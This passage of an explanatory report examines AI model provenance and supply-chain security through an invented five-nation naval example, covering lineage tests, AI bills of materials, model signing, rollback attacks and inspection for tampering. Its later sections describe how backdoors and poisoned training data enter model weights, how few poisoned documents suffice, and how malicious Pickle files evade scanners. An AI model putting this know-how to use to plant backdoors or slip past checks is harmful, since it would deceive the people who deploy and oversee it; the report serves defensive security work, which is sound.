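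The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers kept only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in a more varied one. If the controls are all general-purpose models, two unrelated coding models look like parent and child because both write code. The researchers also assumed nobody was trying to fool the test, but a developer who knew about it could alter a model's answers to hide the parent.

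*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false alarm even with ten controls. Two research models from the Pythia family, trained separately on nearly the same texts, agreed on 79.8% of prompts. One of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%, and no control exceeded 64.5%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the test by Nikolić and colleagues, which uses random prompts, because these prompts came from texts that both models had probably seen in training. But a navy comparing ship recognisers could run into the same problem, since the recognisers' developers may well have used the same public satellite images.

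Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids this kind of false alarm by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their texts before training, so each text's position is random. After training, a model predicts later texts slightly better than earlier ones, and models fine-tuned from it retain traces of this pattern. To test a suspect model, the owner of the possible parent model samples the parent's training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and adjusts for how well an unrelated model predicts it. If later texts score higher, the suspect model probably derives from the owner's. A separately trained model would show this pattern only by chance, even if it was trained on the same texts, because their order would be different.

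The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. On more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test also revealed that a Pythia model many researchers use was almost certainly trained on a different version of the dataset than the one documented.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. At OpenAI's May 2025 prices for a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, that many tokens would cost $179.20. A much bigger obstacle is that the test needs the training data in order, which few companies publish. A company could release the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could run the test. But if nation D suspects that the parent model came from a company in a hostile country, it can hardly count on that company's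 help.

### Cisco's kit and the study of Nemotron and Qwen

Cisco, an American network-equipment company that sells AI security products, has released a free tool called the Model Provenance Kit. The kit first compares the published designs of two models. If that comparison is inconclusive, it computes five measures from the models' weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. It classifies pairs that score above 0.70 as related. Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it classified 107 correctly.

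All four errors involved related models that developers had heavily rebuilt. In some cases, they had trained a model with 4 layers to imitate one with 12 layers and twice the width. In others, they had replaced the whole vocabulary before training the model further on a specialised subject. Cisco attributes these errors to fundamental limits of comparing weights, not to bugs. It missed no ordinary fine-tuned or quantised models, but it chose the test pairs itself, and the results may be worse on other pairs. Two of the five measures also depend on how a model represents its vocabulary, which a ship recogniser does not have.

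Cisco then used the kit in a larger study with VAIL, which develops its own fingerprinting method. Both companies stand to gain if buyers decide that country labels aren't enough. Chang and colleagues, who work at the two companies, studied Nemotron, a model family from the American chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some Nemotron models started from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own. The researchers wanted to know whether fingerprints would still reflect these different origins after NVIDIA had trained the models further and published them under its own name.

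Cisco computes a model's fingerprint from its weights, while VAIL runs the model on fixed inputs and summarises mathematically how it turns them into outputs. Cisco's catalogue held 184 models and VAIL's 1,159. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in each catalogue (15 for Cisco, 100 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models. The table gives the average shares of Qwen models in these lists, with the number of Nemotron models in brackets.

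| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22) | 28.1% (27) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9) | 20.4% (10) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6) | 3.9% (9) |
| All Nemotron models | 15.3% (37) | 21.7% (46) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers kept each model's Qwen share fixed and randomly reassigned the models to the three groups 100,000 times. None of the random assignments matched the real ordering in Cisco's data (p = 0.00001), and only one did in VAIL's (p = 0.00002). Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, did not have more Qwen neighbours than expected from the catalogues. Cisco's result was weaker for all Nemotron models together. Their Qwen share was 1.27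 times the expected share, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.56, so it might not be elevated.

These are averages, and the two groups of models overlap a great deal. In Cisco's data, Qwen's share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's data, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 neighbours, while one built on NVIDIA's weights had 38. A navy therefore could not use this count to decide whether a particular Nemotron model came from Qwen. It would have to compare the model directly with the suspected parent.

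The two methods disagree most about the models built on NVIDIA's own weights. These models have an average Qwen share by Cisco's measure and an above-average share by VAIL's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without sharing its weights. Chang and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but say they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues, methods or samples.

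The study does not claim to reconstruct how any model was trained or to establish that a particular Nemotron model descends from a particular Qwen model. By its standard, establishing descent requires documentation naming the parent, verification of the model files or an authoritative outside analysis. Nor does the study determine where training data came from, whether Alibaba has any access to a running system, or whether any of the models is secure. The catalogues are hand-picked and several Nemotron models are close variants of each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated.

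SecurityWeek's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* said that readers might be using Chinese AI without knowing it. That may well be true, but this study is not the best evidence. The researchers chose Nemotron because NVIDIA had already disclosed its Qwen parents, so a buyer could have found them in the documentation.

### A suspected parent in the five-nation system

In the invented five-nation system, suppose an analyst in nation D notices that the shared model labels a certain kind of car ferry as a destroyer. Model X, a ship recogniser from a company in a country that D's government distrusts, makes the same odd mistake. The publisher of the base model says it trained the model from scratch.

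D should start by comparing the base model with Model X. Both are public in this example, so D doesn't need to ask nation A or the contractor for anything. Its engineers make 999 shuffled copies of the base model. The base model itself has a similarity of 0.31 to Model X, while the closest shuffled copy reaches 0.004, so the p-value is 1/1,000. The engineers then compare the compressed file on D's ships with the base model and get 0.97, which confirms that the contractor's file belongs to the same family.

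D suspected a particular model because of the ferries. If it had instead tested every model in a catalogue of 150, a threshold of 0.01 would have produced one or two false alarms on average. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 150. D would then need a p-value of 1/15,000 or lower, which requires at least 14,999 shuffled copies.

The result leaves three possible explanations. The publisher may have started from Model X, the maker of Model X may have started from the base model, or both may have started from a third model. Model X came out eight months earlier, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because companies often keep a model for months before releasing it. D's best next step is to show the publisher the result and ask for its training records, which is how Upstage cleared its name. If the publisher admits using Model X, D will know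 that its ships may have inherited a flaw. Neither that admission nor the test would be evidence that X's maker can see images on C's servers.

The case would be harder if Model X were available only as an online service. D would have to send it pictures, and should use public ones to avoid revealing which ships interest its navy. Suppose D sends 2,000 pictures. The base model gives the same label as Model X on 71% of them and agrees with the closest control on 69%. A gap of two points or more would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so D cannot conclude anything, even if Model X is the parent. Good controls would also be hard to find, because there are far fewer public ship recognisers than language models.

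### Parents that the tests miss

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the answers of a teacher model. The student can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent, so their null hypothesis is true and their test should find nothing. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as part of a model's lineage, so by their definition that result would be wrong. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a weight comparison that, in its experiments, perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled models. Thakur and Khoury regard this as a strength, and it is one in a dispute about copied weights. But it leaves a gap for a navy worried about backdoors, since Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially built backdoors passed from teacher to student.

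Some methods do test for distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes one that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, and *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) proposes one that queries both models. Both methods test for a named teacher, so nation D would need to suspect a particular model before it could use either.

Training on another model's outputs can be an even less formal kind of derivation. If the publisher of the ship model had used Model X to label its training images and then trained from scratch on those labels, the ferry mistake would have passed from Model X to the ship model without any shared weights. Shared mistakes are therefore a useful clue that two models are related, but they do not show how. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measures how often two language models give the same wrong answer to obscure questions.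 By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B looked like the teacher of several unrelated companies' models, including xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most likely explanation is that many developers had trained on text generated by Llama.

Heavy restructuring is a different problem because it may leave no matching layers to compare. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool skips the layer-by-layer comparison if the number of layers differs. Zhu and colleagues traced Llama 3.2 3B to its larger parent, so removing layers is not enough to hide a model's origin. However, the four errors made by Cisco's kit show that more drastic changes can hide it.

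A search also cannot find a parent that is missing from the catalogue. Cisco's kit came with fingerprints of about 150 base models, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool came with 37. Even a catalogue of everything on Hugging Face would omit models that companies and governments never release. If the real parent is absent, a tool that always reports the closest match will report a wrong one, whereas Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can return "no match". If the publisher of the ship model had started from an unreleased model, nation D would probably get that result and could correct it only with the publisher's own records.

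## Recording and signing each model version

When lineage tests fail, the last resort is the developers' own records, which are easy to write on the day of a release but hard to reconstruct a year later. The five nations therefore need to agree on what to record for each version and how a recipient can check that a record belongs to the file it received.

### The G7's minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cyber agencies, published a list of the minimum elements an AI bill of materials should contain. The list, produced in collaboration with the European Commission, has 50 elements in seven clusters.

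| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, date, tool and signature, and how components depend on each other |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: its components, how data flows between them, its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, lineage, design and training |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash and sensitivity |
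| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The list covers cybersecurity, and none of its 50 elements is dedicated to model accuracy. A record could satisfy all of them without including how often the model misidentifies a frigate as a tanker.

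Five of the model elements identify the model: its name, version, timestamp, producer, and an identifier that software can look up in vulnerability databases. Two more give the hash of the model file and the method used to compute it. The others cover the model's design, inputs and outputs, training, licence, links to outside documents, and a general description. Lineage has no element of its own and belongs in the description, along with the model's capabilities and known weaknesses, so two nations could both follow the guidance and still record lineage in ways that no program can compare. The metadata cluster partly makes up for this with a dependencies element, where an author can state that one component derives largely from another.

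The G7 text allows a record to list several producers, such as the company that pre-trained the model and the one that fine-tuned it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), general guidance that America's cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in 13 other countries, allows only one producer per component. Under that rule, the contractor in nation B would be listed as the sole producer of the compressed model, and nation A as the producer of an earlier component. Either rule would work for the five nations if all of them use it.

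The G7 list creates no requirements or standards, although some countries may demand parts of it under other laws, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). ANSSI, France's cyber agency, expects the list to change as the technology does. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

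### A record for the compressed model

Here is a short version of the record that the contractor in nation B might write for its July release. It is invented, like the rest of the five-nation example, and shows only four characters of each hash.

| Element | Entry | Where the contractor got it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | Ship recogniser, 8-bit; B-SHIP-8 | Chose them itself |
| Version and timestamp | Release 7, 6 July | Chose the number, noted the date |
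| Producers | The publisher, nation A, the contractor | Nation A named the publisher |
| Description | Recognises ships in satellite images; weak on small wooden boats | Nation A |
| Lineage (within the description) | Compressed from 7c1e, which nation A fine-tuned from base model 41ac | Its own log for 7c1e, nation A for 41ac |
| Hash and algorithm | 9f04, SHA-256 | Computed them |
| Properties | 300 million weights, 8 bits each | Read them from the file |
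| Training | Unknown | |
| Dataset content, origin and hash | Unknown | |
| Dataset sensitivity | National security data | Nation A |

The contractor cannot fill in the entries for the training or the images because A keeps both secret. Several other entries are only A's claims, copied into B's record. If A was wrong about the base model, the record repeats the error under the contractor's name.

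The G7 guidance tells authors to write "unknown" for some elements, such as the version if the producer gives none or the hash if they can't access the file. CISA also asks authors to state whether they don't know a fact or are withholding it, and says a recipient may treat a record as incomplete if the author withholds something essential. Neither "unknown" nor "withheld" quite fits here, because the contractor doesn't know what the images are, while nation A knows but won't tell. The most useful entry would be "unknown to the contractor, held by nation A", because nation D would then know whom to ask.

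A could fill one of the gaps by providing a hash of its whole image collection. D could not reconstruct any of the images from the hash, but an inspector who later gained access to A's archive could use it to check whether the images there were the ones A had declared.

Also, none of the list's 13 model elements is specifically for the quantisation settings used in compression, so the contractor would have to put them in the description or in a separate document. These settings matter a good deal for checking the contractor's work.

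### How signing works

A model release usually contains more than weights. Suppose the contractor's release has three files: the weights, a settings file that specifies how to scale each image, and a list of labels. The label list links the model's fourth score to "tanker" and the fifth to "frigate". Anyone who swaps those two lines makes the system label tankers as frigates without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a related attack that works when developers sign only some of the files, as is common. It notes that signing the whole release, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack.

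The remedy is to sign all the files together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a format called OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The contractor's signing program computes a hash of each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It puts the manifest into a fixed layout, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and signs it with the contractor's private key. The program stores the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged.

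A toy version of RSA, a well-known signature method, shows how anyone can check a signature that only one party can make. Let the contractor's public key be the pair (33, 3) and its private key the number 7. If the manifest's hash is 4, the contractor raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Nation D raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has changed a file so that the hash is now 5, the numbers no longer match. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, and no known method on today's computers can do it. (The OMS tools can use a different method, based on elliptic curves, with the same split between a public and a private key.)

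When the release arrives, D first decides whether it trusts this signer for this kind of model. It then checks the signature, computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with those in the manifest. It should also reject any file that the manifest does not list.

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Recipients should check the signature on download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. The second check matters on the patrol vessel, where a model file may sit on a disk for months.

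CoSAI's claim that signing means the risk of a malicious distributor is "completely eliminated" holds only if recipients check the signature and got the public key from somewhere other than the distributor. The developers in Nguyen, Le and Babar's study generally did not check signatures, although at least one producer, NVIDIA, has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025.

### Public logs and national keys

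If a thief copies the contractor's private key, the contractor may not notice for a long time. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the contractor logs in with an ordinary online account and gets a certificate that expires soon afterwards, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A contractor that watches the log will see any signature someone else makes in its name.

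A defence contractor would have trouble using Sigstore's public signing service. *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), the documentation of the main signing tool, lists Google, GitHub and Microsoft as the account providers for developers who sign by hand. All three are American, so a European navy would depend on one of them to confirm its contractor's identity. The service also requires an internet connection, which classified networks don't have, and its public entries would reveal how often the contractor updates a military model.

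The same tool gives the five nations three realistic options: a private copy of the service, ordinary key pairs, or hardware tokens that keep the private key inside a small device.

| | Public log | Log run by the five nations | National keys, no log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing on a closed network | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Who can see each signing | Anyone | The five nations | The signer, and whoever receives the file |
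| How misuse comes to light | The signer sees an unexpected entry | The signer sees an unexpected entry | Somebody finds a file that the signer does not recognise |
| Who else the nations must trust | The log's operator and the account provider | Whoever runs the log | Each nation's key office |

A log of their own, combined with hardware tokens, seems the best choice for the work that A, B and D do. However, one nation has to run the log, and if that were nation C, it could show D one list of entries and E another. D and E could catch this by regularly comparing hashes of the whole log, which takes seconds but has to happen over a channel that C does not control. The publisher can keep using the public log for the base model. Maruseac and colleagues designed the signature format to be the same for every kind of key, so D needs only one checking program.

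The tools are new, and Sigstore still labelled version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as alpha software. An accreditation authority would want its own review before allowing it to be used to control what runs on a warship.

### Ten versions a month

Suppose the nations use each base release in two precisions, nation A's 32-bit model for the servers and the contractor's 8-bit model for ships, and each of the five adapters works with both. Each release then gives 2 × 5 = 10 deployable versions, or 120 a year with monthly updates.

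That count holds only if everybody updates on the same day. In practice, a vessel at sea may keep an old base model and receive a new adapter. If releases from the last *k* months remain in use, there are 2*k* model files and 5*k* adapters, which make 10*k*² possible pairs. With three months in use, there are 90 pairs. The nations meant to deploy only 30 of them, but the other 60 also load without an error message.

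CISA recommends a new bill of materials for every version of a piece of software. At 50 elements each, 120 records a year would contain 6,000 entries, which nobody will keep accurate by hand. But CISA also allows a record to link to the records of its parts. The nations could write a full record for each of the seven files they release each month, or 84 a year, and a short signed record for each approved version. The short record needs only the hashes of the model and the adapter and a reference to the test results. A field computer could then refuse any model and adapter pair that has no signed record.

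Merging removes this option. When D's technicians merge an adapter into the weights, the new file's hash matches neither original, so the signatures from the publisher, A and the contractor are not valid for it. Compression has the same effect. D then runs a file that only D has signed, although others made nearly all of it.

### Signed links between input and output

Build attestations close this gap. The idea comes from SLSA, a set of software-industry guidelines that Google (2023) proposed extending to machine-learning models. If each party signs an attestation that lists the hashes of its inputs and output, the hashes form a chain linking each output to the inputs used to build it.

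| Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Not disclosed | Base model, 41ac |
| Nation A | 41ac, image collection c830 | Fine-tuned model, 7c1e |
| Contractor in nation B | 7c1e | Compressed model, 9f04 |
| Nation D | 9f04, coastal images 50be | D's adapter, d25b |
| Nation D | 9f04, d25b | Merged model, 66e7 |

An officer on the patrol vessel can follow the hashes from the file on the disk, 66e7, up to 41ac. If somebody replaced A's model on its way to the contractor, the chain would break at the contractor's attestation, which would list an input that A never signed. CoSAI places such chains at the second of three maturity levels. The first is a plain signature on each model, and the third adds detailed claims about training and testing that software checks against a policy. In September 2025 the OMS tools supported only plain signatures, with signed provenance planned for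 later releases.

The chain is reliable only if D knows which links to expect. Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, built 36 faulty model releases, each of which lacked some required evidence although all the evidence present was valid. A checker that examined only what it received accepted all 36. Their own system, which works from a list of requirements fixed in advance, rejected all 36 and accepted six non-faulty releases. It also requires several validators to agree, but three simpler checkers that had a complete list did equally well on this test. A simple step for D is to list the five links in advance and treat a missing one as a failure.

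A chain of validly signed records can still contain a false claim. The contractor could put a backdoor into the compressed model and sign a claim that 9f04 came from 7c1e by ordinary rounding. Nation A can test this claim by repeating the rounding, but only if it knows exactly what the contractor did.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often published models come with enough information for this. They could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 recorded how the developer had built the compression software, and GGUF has no field for it. The original weights and the other data were available for up to 148. The zero result therefore reflects missing records and does not mean that nobody could reproduce the files.

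They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of these repositories, all by one developer who documents his work better than most. Using only the published information, they could match one. After they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision the developer had chosen for each table of weights, they matched seven files on Intel-type processors and five on Arm processors, bit for bit.

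The compiler setting matters because of rounding. Take again a computer that keeps three significant digits, now calculating 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.51 − 1.51 = 0. Some processors do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0029. Many compression tools try several step sizes for each block of weights and keep the one with the smallest error. When two step sizes are nearly tied, a difference this small can change which one the tool keeps, and that may change all the stored numbers in the block. The resulting models work equally well. In one comparison, Liu and Tsai found that a standard error measure differed by 0.06%, which was within chance. But the models' hashes differ, so a mismatch no longer shows that anybody cheated. Turning off the one-step calculation made the files identical on both kinds of processor in nearly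 every case where Liu and Tsai had the other details.

Some tools also use calibration data, statistics about which weights matter most for typical inputs. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same texts with the same software release. None of the new file's 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using the new file changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 tables. A partner therefore needs the calibration file itself. The contractor's signed claim should give the hashes of A's model, the calibration file and the output, the precision of each table, the software version and the compiler settings. It should also cover the label list and the settings file.

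The simple rounding in the invented example is easy to check because it has one fixed step and no calibration. D and E could check it too, but only if A gave them its 32-bit weights.

### Old versions and stolen keys

A release's signature stays valid after a better version is released. Suppose the March release misses a new class of minelayer and the April release fixes this. An intruder on nation C's servers could replace the April files with the March files and their signature. Every hash would match and the signature would be valid, because the contractor did sign those files. Security engineers call this a rollback attack.

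The usual defence is to number the releases and have each computer refuse anything older than the newest one it has accepted. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), a study that used a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, combined this with an expiry date and a check that each update fits the model already installed. An expiry date helps when a computer has no record of the newer release. But if releases expire after 60 days and a vessel at sea stays out of contact for 75, the crew will spend the last 15 days either without the model or with one that the rules forbid. Expiry also depends on the device's clock being right, and an intruder with control of the device might set it back.

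The number of the newest release must also be stored where the attacker can't reach it. *Rollbaccine* (2025) explains why an ordinary disk is unsuitable. An attacker who shuts the computer down and restores the whole disk to its state in March also restores the stored number to its March value. After the restart, the software cannot tell this from a harmless crash. D could keep the number in a tamper-resistant chip on the field computer, or have the vessel check the number with a shore station whenever the link is up.

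Sometimes the nations will want to return to an earlier version, for instance if the July release turns out to be worse than June's. A computer that refuses every old version would then keep the worse model in place. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a system in which computers check old versions, like current ones, against a single digest tied to the highest counter value. The five nations could take a similar but simpler approach by signing a new list, number 8, that approves the June files. An intruder could not forge that list, and an attempt to restore list 6 would fail.

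Stolen keys need a different remedy, because a thief can sign files with any version number and any date. The nations have to revoke the key, which means telling every computer to stop accepting it. Revocation is easy to get wrong. In the first version of the software in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, each update named the key that had supposedly signed it. The program accepted a signature from any key in its store, then checked whether the named key had been revoked. An attacker could therefore sign an update with a revoked key, name the current key, and have the update accepted. The researchers found the flaw in a review, corrected it and ran their security tests again.

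Revoking a key also puts legitimate releases in doubt. Suppose someone steals the contractor's key on 1 March and the contractor finds out on 1 June. The contractor released one compressed model in each of March, April and May, and each is used with five adapters, which makes 15 deployable versions. A log shows which of them the contractor signed itself, and that its February release came before the theft. Without a log, D has only the dates inside the signed files, and the thief could have written any date there. This is probably the strongest reason for the five nations to run a log, even though they all trust each other's key offices.

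### Writing the record during training

So far each party has written its own record, and a dishonest party can write a false one. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform generate the record instead. A developer uploads data, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in a sealed environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials and a build attestation. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record.

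The researchers, most of whom work at Ghent University, measured how long it took to write the record on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. It took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest runs, which took 13.5 seconds, and less than 0.2% for the longest, which took 231 seconds. Very large inputs would take longer because the platform has to hash them. At an assumed speed of 500 megabytes per second, hashing the 1.2-gigabyte ship model would take about 2.4 seconds, but hashing 10 terabytes of satellite images would take more than five hours.

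Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected changes to the files after training. To evaluate its security, they mostly go through classes of attack and explain which defence should stop each one, which is weaker evidence than a test by outside attackers. They acknowledge that an attacker who escaped from the sealed environment could corrupt the process, and that one stolen platform key would undermine every record. The platform also accepts poisoned data in a valid format, because it does not check what the images show.

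The prototype supports only standard training jobs in TensorFlow, one of several common software frameworks. It can train image classifiers, so it might work for a simple ship recogniser. It does not cover compression or deployment, and does not yet link one model's record to the next.

Allies would find it hard to agree on who should run such a platform. Its value depends on a neutral observer, but nation A will not upload secret images to a computer that another nation controls. If A runs the platform itself, its partners have to trust A again. Even then, a dishonest engineer on A's training team could no longer falsify the record alone, although A's government still could.

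### Release gates

These records help only if something stops models that fail the checks. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a release gate, a program that every model must pass before it enters a trusted network. The gate checks signatures and build attestations, rejects file formats that can run code when loaded, and scans the files for known problems. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

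In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, and the team can ask the supplier for a signed copy in a safer format. If the organisation has a tool that monitors running programs, it can load the model in isolation, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to contact the internet or start other programs.

Tan and colleagues have published a design and a test plan for the gate but no results, so nobody yet knows how much it would catch or how much it would disrupt work. They intend to test it on malicious software packages, harmful models collected from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They also plan to measure the delay per model, how often the gate stops a harmless model, and how many quarantine notices give useful instructions.

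Nation D could block any file with a broken signature, a revoked key or an old release number, quarantine any file missing one of the five expected links, and allow everything else. Quarantine is the difficult case because nation A may refuse to supply the missing link for reasons of secrecy. D then needs an officer with the authority to accept the model anyway, and a record of that decision. With ten new versions a month, such exceptions could become routine, and the checks would no longer stop any files.

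Even a gate without exceptions would admit a poisoned model if the right people had signed it. In a test of this kind in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, the researchers wrote 150 passages with false answers to 30 questions, added them to the reference texts on the device, and signed the result with the publisher's genuine key as a newer release. A checking program would find nothing wrong with the signature, key or release number of such an update. Repeating the contractor's work would also fail to expose an attack built into the full-precision weights because, as Liu and Tsai point out, honest compression reproduces the attack and the hashes match.

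The labeller in nation A who marks one navy's supply ships as tankers would leave no trace in these records either. The hash of the image collection would be correct because it would be computed from the mislabelled images, and all five links in the chain would be valid. The signatures prove who approved each file. If D later discovers the fault by other means, it can show that the model came from A and that nobody changed it on the way, and A can search one known set of images for the cause.

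## Inspecting a delivered model for tampering

Signed records cannot expose a dishonest labeller, so nation D also has to examine the model itself for two kinds of tampering. Someone may have hidden in the model file a malicious program that runs when a computer loads the file, or trained harmful behaviour into the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends ordinary malware scanning for malicious programs. A navy can avoid most of the danger from such programs by choosing the right file format, but no format helps against harmful behaviour, because the weights of a backdoored model are ordinary numbers.

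### Malicious code in the model file

Pickle, a common older format for model files, stores instructions along with the model's numbers and their descriptions. Python, the programming language most AI developers use, follows these instructions to rebuild the model in memory. The instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so loading a tampered Pickle file can produce a working model and also steal the user's passwords. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store data in a fixed layout without such instructions.

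Pickle is still widely used. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Many YOLO object-recognition models also use Pickle.

Scanners read a Pickle file without running it and look for suspicious functions. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177, and Fickling flagged nearly every file it could read. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms, but it could not read about 30% of the files and missed both examples of an attack the researchers had devised. None of the three could read seven malicious files that other researchers had packaged in unusual ways. All three flagged the same 21 harmless files, mostly YOLO models, because they use a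 general-purpose Python function that attackers also use.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a file would do if a computer loaded it, then uses a language model to judge whether that behaviour looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. If the five nations scanned 84 files a year, they would get about 21 false alarms at PickleScan's false-alarm rate and fewer than one at DITTO's. By default, DITTO sends its findings to a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and hosted by an outside firm. A navy would have to replace it with a model on its own computers, which the design allows, and then measure the error rates again.

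A tool that catches every known attack may miss later ones. *PickleBall* (2025) explains that lists of banned functions always have gaps, because Python's libraries contain so many functions that can do harm. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got malicious files past scanners, four model-sharing sites and a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions. Restricted loaders also reject harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, the loader in *PickleBall* refused 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models.

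The five nations can avoid most of this by agreeing to exchange weights only in a format that cannot contain executable instructions. If the publisher offers its base model only as a Pickle file, nation A can load it once on a computer with no network connection and no secrets, save the weights in a safer format, and erase the computer. The new file has a new hash, so A should sign a record of the conversion. Any program files that come with the model need the same checks as other software.

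### How a backdoor gets into the weights

If a few training examples pair a certain pattern with a false label, the model learns that association along with the correct ones. Suppose, in simplified form, that the ship model's score for "fishing boat" is *s* + 8*t*, where *s* depends on the ship's shape, and *t* is 1 if the pattern is on its deck and 0 if not. A frigate might score 6 as a frigate and 1 as a fishing boat. With the pattern on its deck, its fishing-boat score rises to 9, and the model labels it a fishing boat. Without the pattern, *t* is 0 and the model works normally. In a real model, the effect comes from many weights together, so there is no single 8 for an inspector to find.

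Triggers can be harder to spot than a painted pattern. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning language models, describes backdoors that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic or a style of writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger. A base model could therefore pass every test on delivery and have a backdoor that becomes active only after nation A fine-tunes it, so the five nations need to test after each training step as well as on delivery.

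An attacker may need surprisingly few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind, by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training texts. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

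The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. An attack counted as a success if the phrase raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

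In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in models that operate other software. If this also holds for image models, nation A cannot protect itself from a dishonest labeller by adding more honestly labelled images.

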